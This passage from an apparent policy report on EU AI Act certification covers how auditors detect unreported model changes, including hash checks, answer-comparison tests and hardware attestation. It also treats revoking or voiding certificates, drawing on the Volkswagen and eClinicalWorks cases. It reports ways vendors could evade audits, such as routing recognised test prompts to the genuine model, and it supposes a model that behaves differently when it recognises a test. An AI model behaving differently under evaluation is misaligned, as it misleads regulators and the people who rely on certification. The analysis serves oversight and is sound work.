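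The notified body can close much of this gap itself, because it may attach conditions to a certificate. It could require the vendor to rent a fixed version of the model under a contract that guarantees notice before the supplier retires it. Some suppliers will refuse, and the vendor would then have to choose between the certificate and the supplier.

A harder case is a change to one product that affects another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives scores outside the range on which its vendor tested it, and may perform worse although nobody has altered it. Neither vendor has clearly made a substantial modification, and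 the alarm system's vendor may not know about the change. Only the hospital can see both systems, so its contracts should require notice of planned updates too.

### Criticisms of the definition

All these rules depend on someone being able to tell whether a system is still the same one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act*, separates two questions. The first is whether a system remains the same over time, which the Act covers with its concept of substantial modification. The second is whether two copies in use at the same moment are the same system, and he finds no test in the Act that an auditor could apply to decide this.

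His example is a hospital triage system. During an outbreak, the vendor retrains it overnight for about a month and adds new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable. The vendor insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. The vendor has also licensed the system to twelve institutions. If the hospital's copy fails, a notified body has to know whether its findings apply to the other eleven copies before deciding how much of the certificate to withdraw.

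Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, the set of requirements that define its proper working, and the level at which it meets them. By this test, the new fairness constraints and explanations make the triage system a different one, unless the vendor had planned for them. The proposal would make disputes more orderly, because both sides would have to argue about stated requirements. Someone would still have to judge how wide each level should be. If one level runs from 90% to 100% accuracy, a system can fall from 99% to 90% and still count as the same.

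Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, examine how companies could exploit the definition while technically complying with it. They cite estimates that compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives companies a reason to avoid a second assessment. A deployer could steer a model with carefully chosen prompts instead of retraining it, then argue that it had not really modified the system, even if the effect was identical. Vendors could do the same. Yew and colleagues present these tactics as predictions and acknowledge that there is little documented evidence of them so far.

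Legally, a company should not be able to avoid reporting a change by altering a system's prompt instead of retraining it. The definition of a reportable change depends on whether the change affects compliance or purpose, regardless of the technique. In practice, however, a prompt change leaves less evidence than a training run and is easier to describe as routine. A reporting rule that lists techniques would make avoidance easier, so certification bodies should define reportable changes by their measured effect on certification test results.

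Even a vendor that reports every change to its notified body may leave deployers uninformed. Ferrario and Hatherley call it "update opacity" when users cannot tell why the same input now gives a different output. After an update, a doctor who has learned over a year when to distrust a system may be relying on habits that fit the old version. Many such updates stay within what the notified body approved, so they trigger no new assessment. Announcing every update would not help, because busy users would stop reading the announcements. Ferrario and Hatherley instead propose thresholds above which the vendor must tell affected users about a change, even if the system still complies.

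### The case for leniency

Strict reporting rules can make systems less safe. If a vendor can fix a vulnerability within a day of learning of an attack but must wait for approval, deployers stay exposed in the meantime. According to an explanation filed in a county's records with the EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023), the EAC handles security patches as change orders, so patches wait for both a laboratory and the EAC. A review of 100 hours, the upper limit for a minor software change, would occupy one engineer for two and a half working weeks.

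Schnurr argues more broadly that a broad reading of "substantial modification" would discourage vendors from improving their systems, and that routine updates should normally fall outside it. His paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a lenient rule, though they are not responsible for its content. His argument is sound against requiring new assessments but weaker against a duty to report, because a short notice sent on the day of release does not delay the update.

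Annex VII requires vendors to give notice when they intend to make a change, and it has no fast route for urgent fixes. The EAC, by contrast, can allow an essential modification without the usual certification shortly before an election, if a state's chief election official supports the request. The manufacturer must then have the modification tested after the election. An AI scheme could adapt this by letting vendors install security fixes at once, provided that they report them the same day and submit test results within a few weeks. Vendors should have to show that each fix was urgent, so that they can't avoid giving advance notice by labelling routine updates as security fixes.

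Another way to reduce the burden is to limit how much of the evidence behind an approval a change affects. Srivastava (2026) proposes in *R-BED* recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. A change to a component then affects only the evidence that depends on it, and the size of the effect depends on the strength of that dependence and the size of the change.

| Strength of dependence | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
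|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a set deadline, but it can't support a new one. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unresolved, and the approver must reconsider any approval that depends on that evidence. Evidence with no listed dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, so vendors gain nothing by leaving the list blank.

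In the stadium example, a new face-matching model would invalidate the measured error rates. Tests of how well staff overrule false alarms would need repeating, because a different model makes different mistakes, but tests of who can log in would remain valid. This resembles the EAC's practice of testing a modification and the subsystems it affects, except that it establishes which tests depend on which parts of the system before anyone has an interest in the answer. Srivastava has not tested the proposal in practice. It will also save the least retesting when the model changes, since most of the important evidence about an AI system depends on the model. Someone other than the vendor must grade the size of each change, or vendors will tend to report major changes as minor.

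The proposal does not cover the build-up of many small changes, for which Srivastava recommends a separate limit. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether a series of minor updates has together become substantial. Twelve monthly updates that each raise the false alarm rate by 6% will double it within a year (1.06¹² is about 2.01). A vendor that compares each release only with the previous one will never see a change larger than 6%, so vendors should compare each release with the version that the notified body certified.

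## Finding changes that a vendor did not report

A certification body that relies on vendors' reports will miss changes that a vendor overlooked, misjudged or hid. It can look for them in the system's files and answers, the hardware that runs it, and the vendor's records. These methods need different kinds of access, and most can show only that something changed.

| Method | Access the certification body needs | What a positive result establishes |
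|---|---|---|
| Comparing file hashes | The machine that runs the system, and a trusted list of hashes | The installed files differ from the certified ones |
| Comparing answers | Permission to send prompts, and answers recorded at certification | The system answers differently, for whatever reason |
| Hardware attestation | The vendor's cooperation and suitable processors | The machine loaded something other than the certified files |
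| Auditing change records | The vendor's logs, staff and premises | The vendor made a change and did not report it |
| Reports from staff and customers | A channel for receiving them | Nothing yet, but they indicate where to look |

### Comparing files with the certified version

If an inspector can access the machine that runs the system, comparing files takes little effort and is close to conclusive. The inspector computes a hash, a short string of characters that an algorithm derives from a file, and compares it with the hash of the certified file. Identical files always have the same hash, and changing even one character of a file produces a completely different one.

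The comparison needs a trustworthy reference, which the US voting system programme creates through a "trusted build". The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) describes this as turning source code into a program with enough checks to show that the program faithfully represents the code. Under the EAC's draft manual, an accredited laboratory checks the hashes of the source code and of the computer environment that will compile it, compiles the program, and makes installation disks. Before testing ends, the laboratory installs the program on the system under test and records the hash of every voting system file on each device. These steps connect the code the laboratory reviewed to the machine it tested. The laboratory then sends the EAC a list of trusted hashes. One such list (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2025) pairs the name of each installer file with its 64-character hash.

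The manufacturer must supply tools that let election officials compare a machine in the field with this list. The draft manual requires that the tools suit people with limited technical knowledge, and that they obtain the hashes without using software installed on the voting system. Otherwise an altered machine could return the expected hash.

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Cochise County Elections Department, AZ Hash Verification Project Report* (2026) describes such a check in Arizona in September 2025. County staff copied the software from each scanner onto a USB drive, computed the hashes on a separate laptop and compared them with the trusted hashes. They checked the central workstation, all 23 polling-place scanners, four high-speed scanners and seven randomly chosen ballot-marking devices, and every hash matched. A review in Benton County, Washington, had the same result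 (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, 2026). These reviews show that the method is practical, but they are weak evidence that altered machines are rare. The commission can review machines in the field only by invitation or with permission, and Cochise County volunteered. The sample of ballot-marking devices was also small. If one device in ten had altered software, a random sample of seven would miss all of them about 48% of the time.

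The checking tool can itself be faulty. *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, by Appel and Greenhalgh, discusses a Texas examiner's 2020 report on a hash-checking script from the voting machine manufacturer ES&S. The script reported a match even when the reference hash was missing. ES&S also told its technicians to take the reference hash from the first installation, so whatever they installed first would pass every later check. Before trusting its tool, a certification body should test it on a deliberately altered file and with no reference hash.

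A mismatch does not prove bad intent. The news site WhoWhatWhy reported that ES&S had installed updates on some Texas voting machines by an uncertified USB method, and that the resulting software failed the hash check. The consequences can still be severe. One sentence of the EAC's draft manual states that any unauthorised modification voids the certificate, although a separate chapter sets out a decertification procedure.

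Hash comparison also works for AI that runs on the deployer's own computers, such as a face recognition system in a stadium's control room. The hashed files must include the model's parameters, the decision thresholds, any standing instructions to the model and the software that runs it, because a change to any of these can alter the results. But the method fails when the model runs on the vendor's servers, because the certification body sees only the model's answers and cannot compute the model's hash from them. The vendor could send a correct hash of the certified file while using a different model to answer customers.

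### Comparing a hosted model's answers

A certification body can look for unreported changes by recording many of a model's answers at certification, sending the same prompts later and comparing the two sets of answers. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a single different answer does not show that the model has changed. The certification body has to test whether the two sets differ by more than chance would explain.

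Early work compared scores on fixed tasks. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. OpenAI had labelled the two versions as different, so the result showed how much behaviour can change between releases, but it didn't show that anyone had concealed a change.

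Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the comparison into a formal test. Their measure takes the average similarity between answers within each set and subtracts the average similarity between answers from different sets:

average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference model, y and y′ are answers from the hosted one, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or character. If both sets come from the same model, the result should be near zero. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The alterations included fine-tuning (further training) and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters at lower precision to save money. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which hosting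 companies offer a model, for four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the model Meta had published. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested. Together AI's endpoints all passed.

A vendor that wants to hide a change can defeat this kind of test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that if a vendor answers only 20% of requests with a quantised model, the test does no better than chance. A vendor can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. To counter this, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that resemble ordinary traffic. Its test compares each answer from the hosted model with many from a trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) instead removes randomness from the comparison. If the vendor shares the random seed behind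 an answer, an auditor with a trusted copy can rerun the generation and compare the words directly.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test, which would cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint to run every hour. It sends a model the single letter "x" and reads the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible first words. These carry far more information than the chosen word, and in laboratory tests the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. They could not confirm their findings, because when they asked about earlier suspected changes, two companies declined to share details and two others did not reply. The method's reach is also limited, since only 23% of the endpoints they could contact on one large marketplace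 returned these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. The researchers looked for prompts where two first words are almost exactly tied for most likely, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even with randomness turned off. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two words stops appearing. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of up to five such prompts, then collected three new answers to each prompt every day. In 23 days they found lasting changes at eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirms one of these changes. On 29 January the company redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model.

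So sensitive a test will also react to harmless changes in how a company runs a model. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate the two. It scores each answer by how surprising it would be coming from the certified model:

z = (S − H) / σ

S is the answer's total surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability), H is the total expected from the model, and σ is the standard deviation. A harmless change of settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the method cancels any common shift and then counts the answers that still score above 3. Answers from a substitute model tend to stand out individually, even if they make up only a tenth of the answers.

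The researchers tried this on 26 endpoints that they presumed honest based on the companies' documentation and a short check. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request type. But when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the detection rate for longer answers was 69% with one company's copy and zero with the developer's own. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a vendor has not changed its model.

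*API-TAIL* also needs a full copy of the certified model. Under the AI Act, a notified body can demand access to the model only as a last resort, so most will have to rely on recorded answers. This may be easier than it is for the language models studied in this research, because the Act's first certificates will mostly cover biometrics. A face-matching model normally gives the same pair of photographs the same score each time. A notified body could store the scores for 10,000 pairs and investigate any that later change by more than a rounding error, though it would need to keep the photographs secret from the vendor.

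### False alarms from weekly tests

Suppose a certification body asks a hosted medical assistant the same borderline question 1,000 times at certification, and the assistant answers "see a doctor today" 620 times. A year later, it gives that answer in 550 of 1,000 runs. The share across both sets is 58.5%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.585 × 0.415 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or about 2.2 percentage points. The difference of 7 points is about 3.2 standard errors. An unchanged system would produce a difference at least this large about once in 670 comparisons.

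That looks like strong evidence if the certification body ran one test. If it tests 200 systems every week, it runs 10,400 tests a year, and chance alone will produce many alarms.

| Threshold for an alarm | Expected false alarms a year if no system has changed | Chance that one test catches a fall from 62% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 520 | 89% |
| 1% | 104 | 73% |
| 0.1% | About 10 | 45% |

The medical assistant's fall would not trigger an alarm at the 0.1% threshold, which requires about 3.3 standard errors. The certification body can improve its chances of detecting such a fall by recording more answers at the start. With 10,000 runs at certification instead of 1,000, the same fall would be about 4.3 standard errors. The body must record these answers before issuing the certificate, because it can't test the old system later unless it has kept a copy.

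Comparing every weekly test with the same recorded answers also makes false alarms cluster. If the answers sampled at certification happened to be unusual, a vendor that has changed nothing may face alarms month after month. A confirmation test that reuses those answers would repeat the error, so the certification body should confirm an alarm with different prompts whose answers it also recorded at certification.

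Certification bodies can instead set one limit on false alarms for the whole monitoring period. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general approach, in which a running statistic triggers an alarm when it crosses a boundary. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) gives a version for safety failures. The evaluator registers an acceptable failure rate in advance, say 1%, and starts a score at 1. To test for a rate of 2%, the evaluator multiplies the score by 2 (0.02/0.01) after each failure and by about 0.99 (0.98/0.99) after each success. The full method averages such scores over many possible failure rates and triggers the alarm when the average reaches 1/α. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20, and a system that stays within the registered rate has at most a 5% chance of triggering the alarm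 during the period. Monitoring 200 such systems for a year would produce at most ten false alarms on average, however often anyone checks the scores.

In that paper, crossing the boundary triggers revocation. This is too drastic for a safety certificate, and an alarm should only open a case. The method also detects only a rise in failures, so it would miss a change that does not affect the failure rate.

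With a strict threshold, false alarms may be a smaller problem than real but harmless changes. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, 200 systems would change about 170 times a year. A certification body using the 5% threshold would get about three false alarms for every real change, but with the 0.1% threshold, most alarms would come from real changes. The body would then have to work out which of those changes the vendor should have reported.

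### Hardware that identifies the running model

Hardware attestation extends hash comparison to machines that the inspector cannot access. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates code and data even from the computer's own operating system. As *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains, the hardware hashes the code and data as they load and signs a report containing the hash. The certification body checks the signature, which traces back to the processor's manufacturer, and compares the reported hash with the certified one.

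*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to safety tests. The secure hardware runs the test on the model and signs a record that binds the hashes of the model and the test to the result. When the same model later serves customers, the hardware can also sign a statement linking the model and its test result to a particular prompt and answer. A deployer could then check that the answer came from the tested model. Without this check, a vendor could attest one server honestly and send most requests to another.

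If vendors worry about trade secrets, the certification body can vouch for a program without publishing it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a scheme in which an auditor certifies that a program with a given hash has certain properties. To check that the running program has those properties, an outsider needs only the certificate and proof that the program has the same hash.

Voting technology offers a simpler way to check for unreported changes. *Signed Hash Validation*, a page from the supplier VotingWorks, describes a machine that uses a security chip to sign its software hash, version number and the current time, then shows the result as a QR code that officials can scan. Including the time makes it harder to pass off an old, clean result as a new one.

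This protection need not slow a model prohibitively. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one graphics processor with and without it. The protection reduced throughput by less than 3% when 64 requests arrived together and by about 15% when requests came one at a time. The slowdown might differ for a large model spread over many processors.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges that attestation still requires trust in the hardware manufacturer. It also warns that many installations measure only how the computer started up and not the model file, in which case the vendor could swap the model without affecting the signed report. Attestation would also miss a change to a database or a standing instruction outside the measured files. Vendors have to build attestation into their servers, so a certification body that wants it should make it a condition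 of the certificate from the start.

### Audits, change logs and tips

A vendor's own records can show what changed, when and on whose orders. The certification body can require a log of every release, including changes to prompts, thresholds and suppliers' models, and compare it with the dates of statistical alarms. An alarm with no matching entry suggests that the log is incomplete or that something changed without the vendor's knowledge. The certification body could collect a hash of the log every week to stop the vendor from rewriting it.

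Point 5.3 of Annex VII to the AI Act requires notified bodies to audit the vendor's quality management system periodically, and lets them run additional tests on certified systems during these audits. The Annex sets no interval between audits. If a notified body audits once a year on a random date and relies only on tests, it has about a 12% chance of catching a change that was live for six weeks. Checking records improves those odds, because they can show a change that the vendor has since reversed. An auditor could pick 20 releases at random and, for each one, ask to see either the vendor's notice to the notified body or its reasons for not sending one.

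Notified bodies also have the right to enter the premises where the vendor designs, develops and tests its systems. Annex VII does not mention the data centre where the system runs, which often belongs to another company. A notified body that expects to need the data centre's records should make access to them a condition of the certificate.

Customers sometimes notice a change before the vendor understands it. In August 2025, users began reporting worse answers from Claude, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced them to three infrastructure bugs. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problems at first looked like normal variation. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to one model. A certification body can use customer reports as an early warning and check them by comparing the system's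 current answers with those it recorded at certification.

A vendor's staff can report the date and nature of a change, which customers cannot. In 2025, altered instructions reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. When someone bypasses the normal release process, the official log may not record the change, and a colleague may be the only source. An anonymous tip would be too weak to support revocation, but the certification body can use it to decide which feature to test and which week's records to request.

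### From changed behaviour to a broken duty

If the certification body repeats its test of the medical assistant and confirms that answer A has become less common, it still does not know whether the vendor did anything wrong. The change might be an improvement if the certified system sent too many healthy people to the doctor.

The certification body should first rule out random sampling as the cause of a shift in the answers, which it can usually do by running a larger test with new prompts. It should then check its own test. A different temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, or a default instruction that the vendor adds to each prompt could produce the same shift without any change to the model. *API-TAIL* describes a model whose own developer runs it with a setting that discourages repetition. The developer's endpoint passed the test only because the researchers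 had allowed for that setting. Otherwise, the result would have wrongly indicated that the developer had replaced its own model.

New hardware can also change a model's answers, even when the model file is identical. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several hosting services and to their own copies of the same models. The outputs never matched exactly. Other customers' requests can also affect the answers, because servers process requests in groups, which slightly alters the calculations. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 method cannot distinguish such causes from a new model. They argue that companies should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, whatever its cause. This is reasonable to ask of a hosting company, but the AI Act's duty to report is narrower.

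A vendor's supplier may have made the change. When Together AI redirected requests to a different Mistral model, any vendor that had built a product on the old model would have received answers from the new one without changing its own code. The vendor could have learned of the switch from the public change log.

To establish a breach, the certification body must show what changed, that the change was reportable and not already covered by an approved plan, and that the vendor intended it or knew about it. Statistical tests can date the change and measure its effect. The other evidence has to come from release records, messages, interviews, or attestation reports that show a new model hash. If the vendor cannot produce the records that its quality management system requires, that is a separate nonconformity, which is often easier to prove than the failure to report the change.

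Sending the vendor the test results also prevents it from later claiming ignorance. Once the vendor traces the results to a reportable change, it must report that change, even if a supplier made it months earlier. The certification body should therefore send its results promptly, keep proof of when it sent them, and ask for a written explanation.

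## Certificates issued on false information or by an unreliable certifier

A certification body has to take much of a vendor's file on trust. It can rerun some tests, but it was not present when the vendor collected its training data or chose which results to report. If part of the file turns out to be wrong, the certification body has to decide whether the certificate should remain valid. If the certification body's own work was unreliable, every certificate it has issued is in doubt.

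### False statements, omissions and honest mistakes

Suppose a vendor tells a notified body that its face recognition system misses 2% of the people it should recognise, when the true figure is 6%. If an engineer copied the number from the wrong spreadsheet, the vendor made an honest mistake. If the vendor knew the figure was 6%, it deliberately made a false statement. If it measured 2% in daylight and 10% at night but reported only the daylight result, every number in the file was correct, but the omission misled the notified body just as badly.

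The certificate is equally unreliable in all these cases. Whether it should stay in force depends more on whether the notified body would have issued it knowing the truth than on the vendor's state of mind. The notified body can correct the file and keep the certificate in force if the standard allows the system to miss 8% of people. If the standard allows only 3%, the vendor can keep the certificate only by repairing the system, even if the mistake was innocent.

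Intent matters more for deciding how much of the remaining file to doubt. A vendor that lied about one result may have had the same reason to lie about others, and a spot check can easily miss other false results. If five of a file's 60 test results are false, a notified body that rechecks six at random has a 58% chance of finding none of the false ones. After a deliberate falsehood, it should recheck every result on which the certificate depends.

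American vehicle emissions rules distinguish between revoking a certificate and treating it as void from the start. A manufacturer cannot sell a new vehicle in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's rule for cars, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), allows it to suspend or revoke a certificate if the manufacturer submitted false or incomplete information and the agency finds the infraction substantial. If the manufacturer did so knowingly, the EPA may treat the certificate as void from the start. The manufacturer must prove that it met the certificate's conditions or that any failure was not substantial. A rule that FindLaw reproduces adds a useful test for voiding: the manufacturer's misconduct must have contributed substantially to the decision to issue the certificate.

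The EPA's rule for small engines, in eCFR's *What decisions may EPA make regarding a certificate of conformity?*, extends the ground of false information to anything a manufacturer does after applying that makes the information in its application false or incomplete. A company that described its product truthfully and then secretly changed it would fall under the rule. An AI scheme could borrow this wording to cover false applications and unreported changes under one ground.

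Many disputes will be about judgement rather than fact, such as whether a vendor's test photographs resembled the people its system would meet. The EPA's car rules have a separate procedure for judgements made by the manufacturer. The agency may suspend or void the certificate if the manufacturer deliberately used incorrect information, deliberately overlooked important information, or had no rational basis for its decision. If the decision was defensible but another would have been better, the agency notifies the manufacturer and gives it at least 30 days to respond.

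ONC's rules for health records software, in the Code of Federal Regulations, do not mention intent among the grounds for ending a certificate, so ONC can act against a certificate over incomplete information, whatever the reason. This is the better model for revoking AI certificates, since a certification body that had to prove what a vendor's managers knew might have to leave a bad certificate in place for years. Intent should instead affect whether the certification body voids the certificate retroactively, whether it gives the vendor time to fix the problem, and how large a fine the authorities impose.

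### Fines under the AI Act

The AI Act follows this division in part. Withdrawal under Article 44 does not depend on fault, but fines under Article 99 take into account whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. The amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces also lists what the company gained, how far it cooperated, and whether it reported the infringement itself as factors in fines.

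Under Article 99(5), a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to a notified body or a national authority can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two. The July 2026 amendment extended this lower maximum to "small mid-caps", the next size of company up.

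| Company | Annual turnover | Maximum fine for false information |
|---|---|---|
| Small enterprise | €10 million | €100,000 |
| Small mid-cap | €100 million | €1 million |
| Larger company | €300 million | €7.5 million |
| Very large company | €5 billion | €50 million |

A fine of €100,000 is a weak deterrent for the smallest vendors, because it is only a quarter of the €400,000 that compliance with the Act could cost for some systems, according to estimates that Yew and colleagues cite. The threat of losing the certificate will usually matter more to them.

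The provision also applies only to information given "in reply to a request". A vendor that volunteers a false figure in its application has arguably not replied to a request. It might still face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching its general duties as a provider, but the authority would have to show which duty it breached. A notified body can avoid this problem by asking the vendor in writing to confirm each fact that the certificate depends on. The answers are then replies to a request, and a vendor that left out its night-time results would have to either disclose them or lie.

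A notified body cannot impose these fines and has to pass its evidence to the national authorities. They will want the original documents, so the notified body should preserve the vendor's file before telling the vendor what it suspects.

### Revoking from today or voiding from the start

Under the EPA's car rule, revoking a certificate only stops the manufacturer from selling the vehicles it still has. Voiding the certificate also applies to vehicles already with customers, which means the manufacturer sold each of them without a certificate. This part of the rule was unchanged in late 2025, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

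The EPA can reach a similar result without voiding a certificate, because its certificates cover only vehicles that match the manufacturer's application "in all material respects". A vehicle that differs materially was never covered, even though the certificate remains valid.

| | Revocation | Voiding | Product never covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground in the EPA's rules | Substantial false or incomplete information | The same, if the manufacturer acted knowingly | The product differs materially from the application |
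| Decision needed to end the certificate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Products already sold | Keep their certificate | Lose it retroactively | Never had one |

The financial difference can be large, because the manufacturer may owe a penalty for every uncertified product. One EPA rule on eCFR allows up to $44,539 for each engine or piece of equipment. In practice, the agency may settle for far less. According to vLex's *Taotao U.S. Inc. v. United States Envtl. Prot. Agency*, an EPA appeals board in March 2020 upheld a penalty of about $1.6 million, or less than $15 a vehicle, against importers of 109,964 motorcycles and recreational vehicles whose catalytic converters did not match the designs in the applications. The companies challenged the penalty in federal court.

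Voiding a certificate, or treating it as never valid, rightly aims to stop a vendor from keeping the benefits of deceit. If a certification body can revoke a certificate only from the day it discovers the lie, a vendor that hides the truth for three years keeps the benefit of three years of certified sales. Customers who paid extra for a certified product also have a stronger claim to a refund if the certificate was never valid.

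Voiding a certificate can hurt customers who did nothing wrong. Suppose 40 shopping centres have used a certified face recognition system for 18 months, under insurance policies that require certification. If the certification body voids the certificate, an insurer may refuse to pay for an incident from last year. The shopping centres could not have detected the vendor's lie, and some might have bought a different product if they had known.

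An AI scheme could avoid this by voiding the certificate only against the vendor. The vendor would lose the right to rely on it for any period, while a deployer that relied on it in good faith could treat it as valid until the certification body announced its decision. Since the AI Act has no separate measure for voiding certificates, a notified body would have to write such terms into its contract with the vendor, and deployers would need matching terms in their purchase contracts and insurance. Those terms could not take away the rights of people the system harmed, which should depend on what the system did to them rather than on the status of its certificate.

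A notified body could also copy the EPA and state on the certificate that it covers only a system matching the technical documentation in all material respects. This would make it easier to act against a vendor that described one system and sold another. However, the certificate would still look valid to deployers, so the notified body would still have to investigate and announce the mismatch.

### Off-road vehicles: a consultant's data

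The EPA's first large voiding case for recreational vehicles concerned data from an outside consultant. In 2010 the agency voided certificates for up to 200,000 imported off-road motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles because it suspected that the emissions information was incomplete or false. The agency acted after a lengthy investigation and had voided certificates for any type of vehicle only once before, according to Environmental Protection's *EPA Voids Import Certificates for Small Recreational Vehicles* (2010). *EPA withdraws approval of 200,000 off-road vehicles* reports that the agency alleged that the companies' consultant, MotorScience Enterprise, which advertised a 99.5% success rate in winning certification, had intentionally falsified the data or left some out.

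The EPA later took the same action over certificates covering up to 74,000 motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles from China. The National Law Review reported that the agency had issued the certificates to two related companies between 2006 and 2012, so the oldest had been in place for years.

Some AI vendors hire outside consultants to test their systems and prepare their applications. If a consultant invents results, the certificate is unreliable even if the vendor believed them. Certification bodies should hold vendors responsible for everything submitted on their behalf, and consider a vendor's ignorance only when deciding on penalties. When they catch a consultant falsifying data, they should also recheck the files it prepared for other vendors.

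### Volkswagen: software that recognised the test

Volkswagen hid software that detected when a car was undergoing an official emissions test. According to the Justice Department's *Complaint* (2016), the software in the 2.0-litre diesel engines used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test procedure, the car ran a setting that kept emissions within the limits. On the road it switched to a different setting and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Cars with 3.0-litre diesel engines had similar software and emitted up to nine times the limit.

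Outside researchers found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. In May 2014, West Virginia University published a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, in which emissions from two Volkswagen models were far above the limits. The California Air Resources Board, in coordination with the EPA, then questioned Volkswagen. In October 2014 the company blamed unidentified technical problems and driving conditions that the official test did not represent. It recalled cars for a software update, but when California retested them, emissions had fallen only a little.

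Volkswagen admitted the deception about the smaller engines in September 2015, about 16 months after the university published its results. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that the admission came after the two agencies demanded an explanation. In October, the head of Volkswagen's American company told Congress that the software had been installed deliberately to deceive. Yet when the EPA accused the company in November of using similar software in the larger engines, Volkswagen denied it, then admitted it three weeks later.

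The Justice Department argued that the certificates had never covered the cars, because Volkswagen's applications had not disclosed the software, so it did not need to void them. The possible penalty for uncertified sales alone exceeded $20 billion, at up to $37,500 a car for most of the roughly 580,000 cars. According to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims that included the EPA's. It had already reached a multi-billion-dollar settlement over the smaller engines.

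Owners could continue to drive and resell their cars, even though the government maintained that no certificate had ever covered them. But they waited a long time for repairs. The EPA and California approved the first modification in January 2017 and were still approving others in July 2018. The regulators rejected one proposal, for Passats with manual transmissions. This experience supports treating a vendor's liability separately from a deployer's right to keep using a product, at least where continued use is not an immediate danger. An AI system that could injure patients should not get the same leniency.

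An AI vendor could cheat as Volkswagen did, by giving a certification body's test accounts a better model than its customers get. The case is harder if a model learns to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. The vendor has not lied if it doesn't know. But if its own experiments show that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, leaving this out of the application is as serious as Volkswagen's deception. Certification bodies should therefore ask every vendor directly whether it has seen such behaviour.

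The Volkswagen case also shows why a certification body should not rely on a fixed, published procedure. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for software designed to cheat emissions tests to its oversight. For AI, the closest equivalent to a road test is to compare the system's answers in the laboratory with its answers to real users' requests, with suitable privacy protection.

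### eClinicalWorks: answers typed in for the exam

The case closest to AI certification concerns eClinicalWorks, an American company whose health records software was certified under the federal programme that ONC oversees. The software had to be able to retrieve any standard drug code from a complete database. The government alleged that the company instead typed the 16 codes used in the test into the software. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million to Settle False Claims* lists other alleged defects: the software did not accurately record users' actions in its audit log, did not reliably check for drug interactions in some situations, and did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to a competitor's product.

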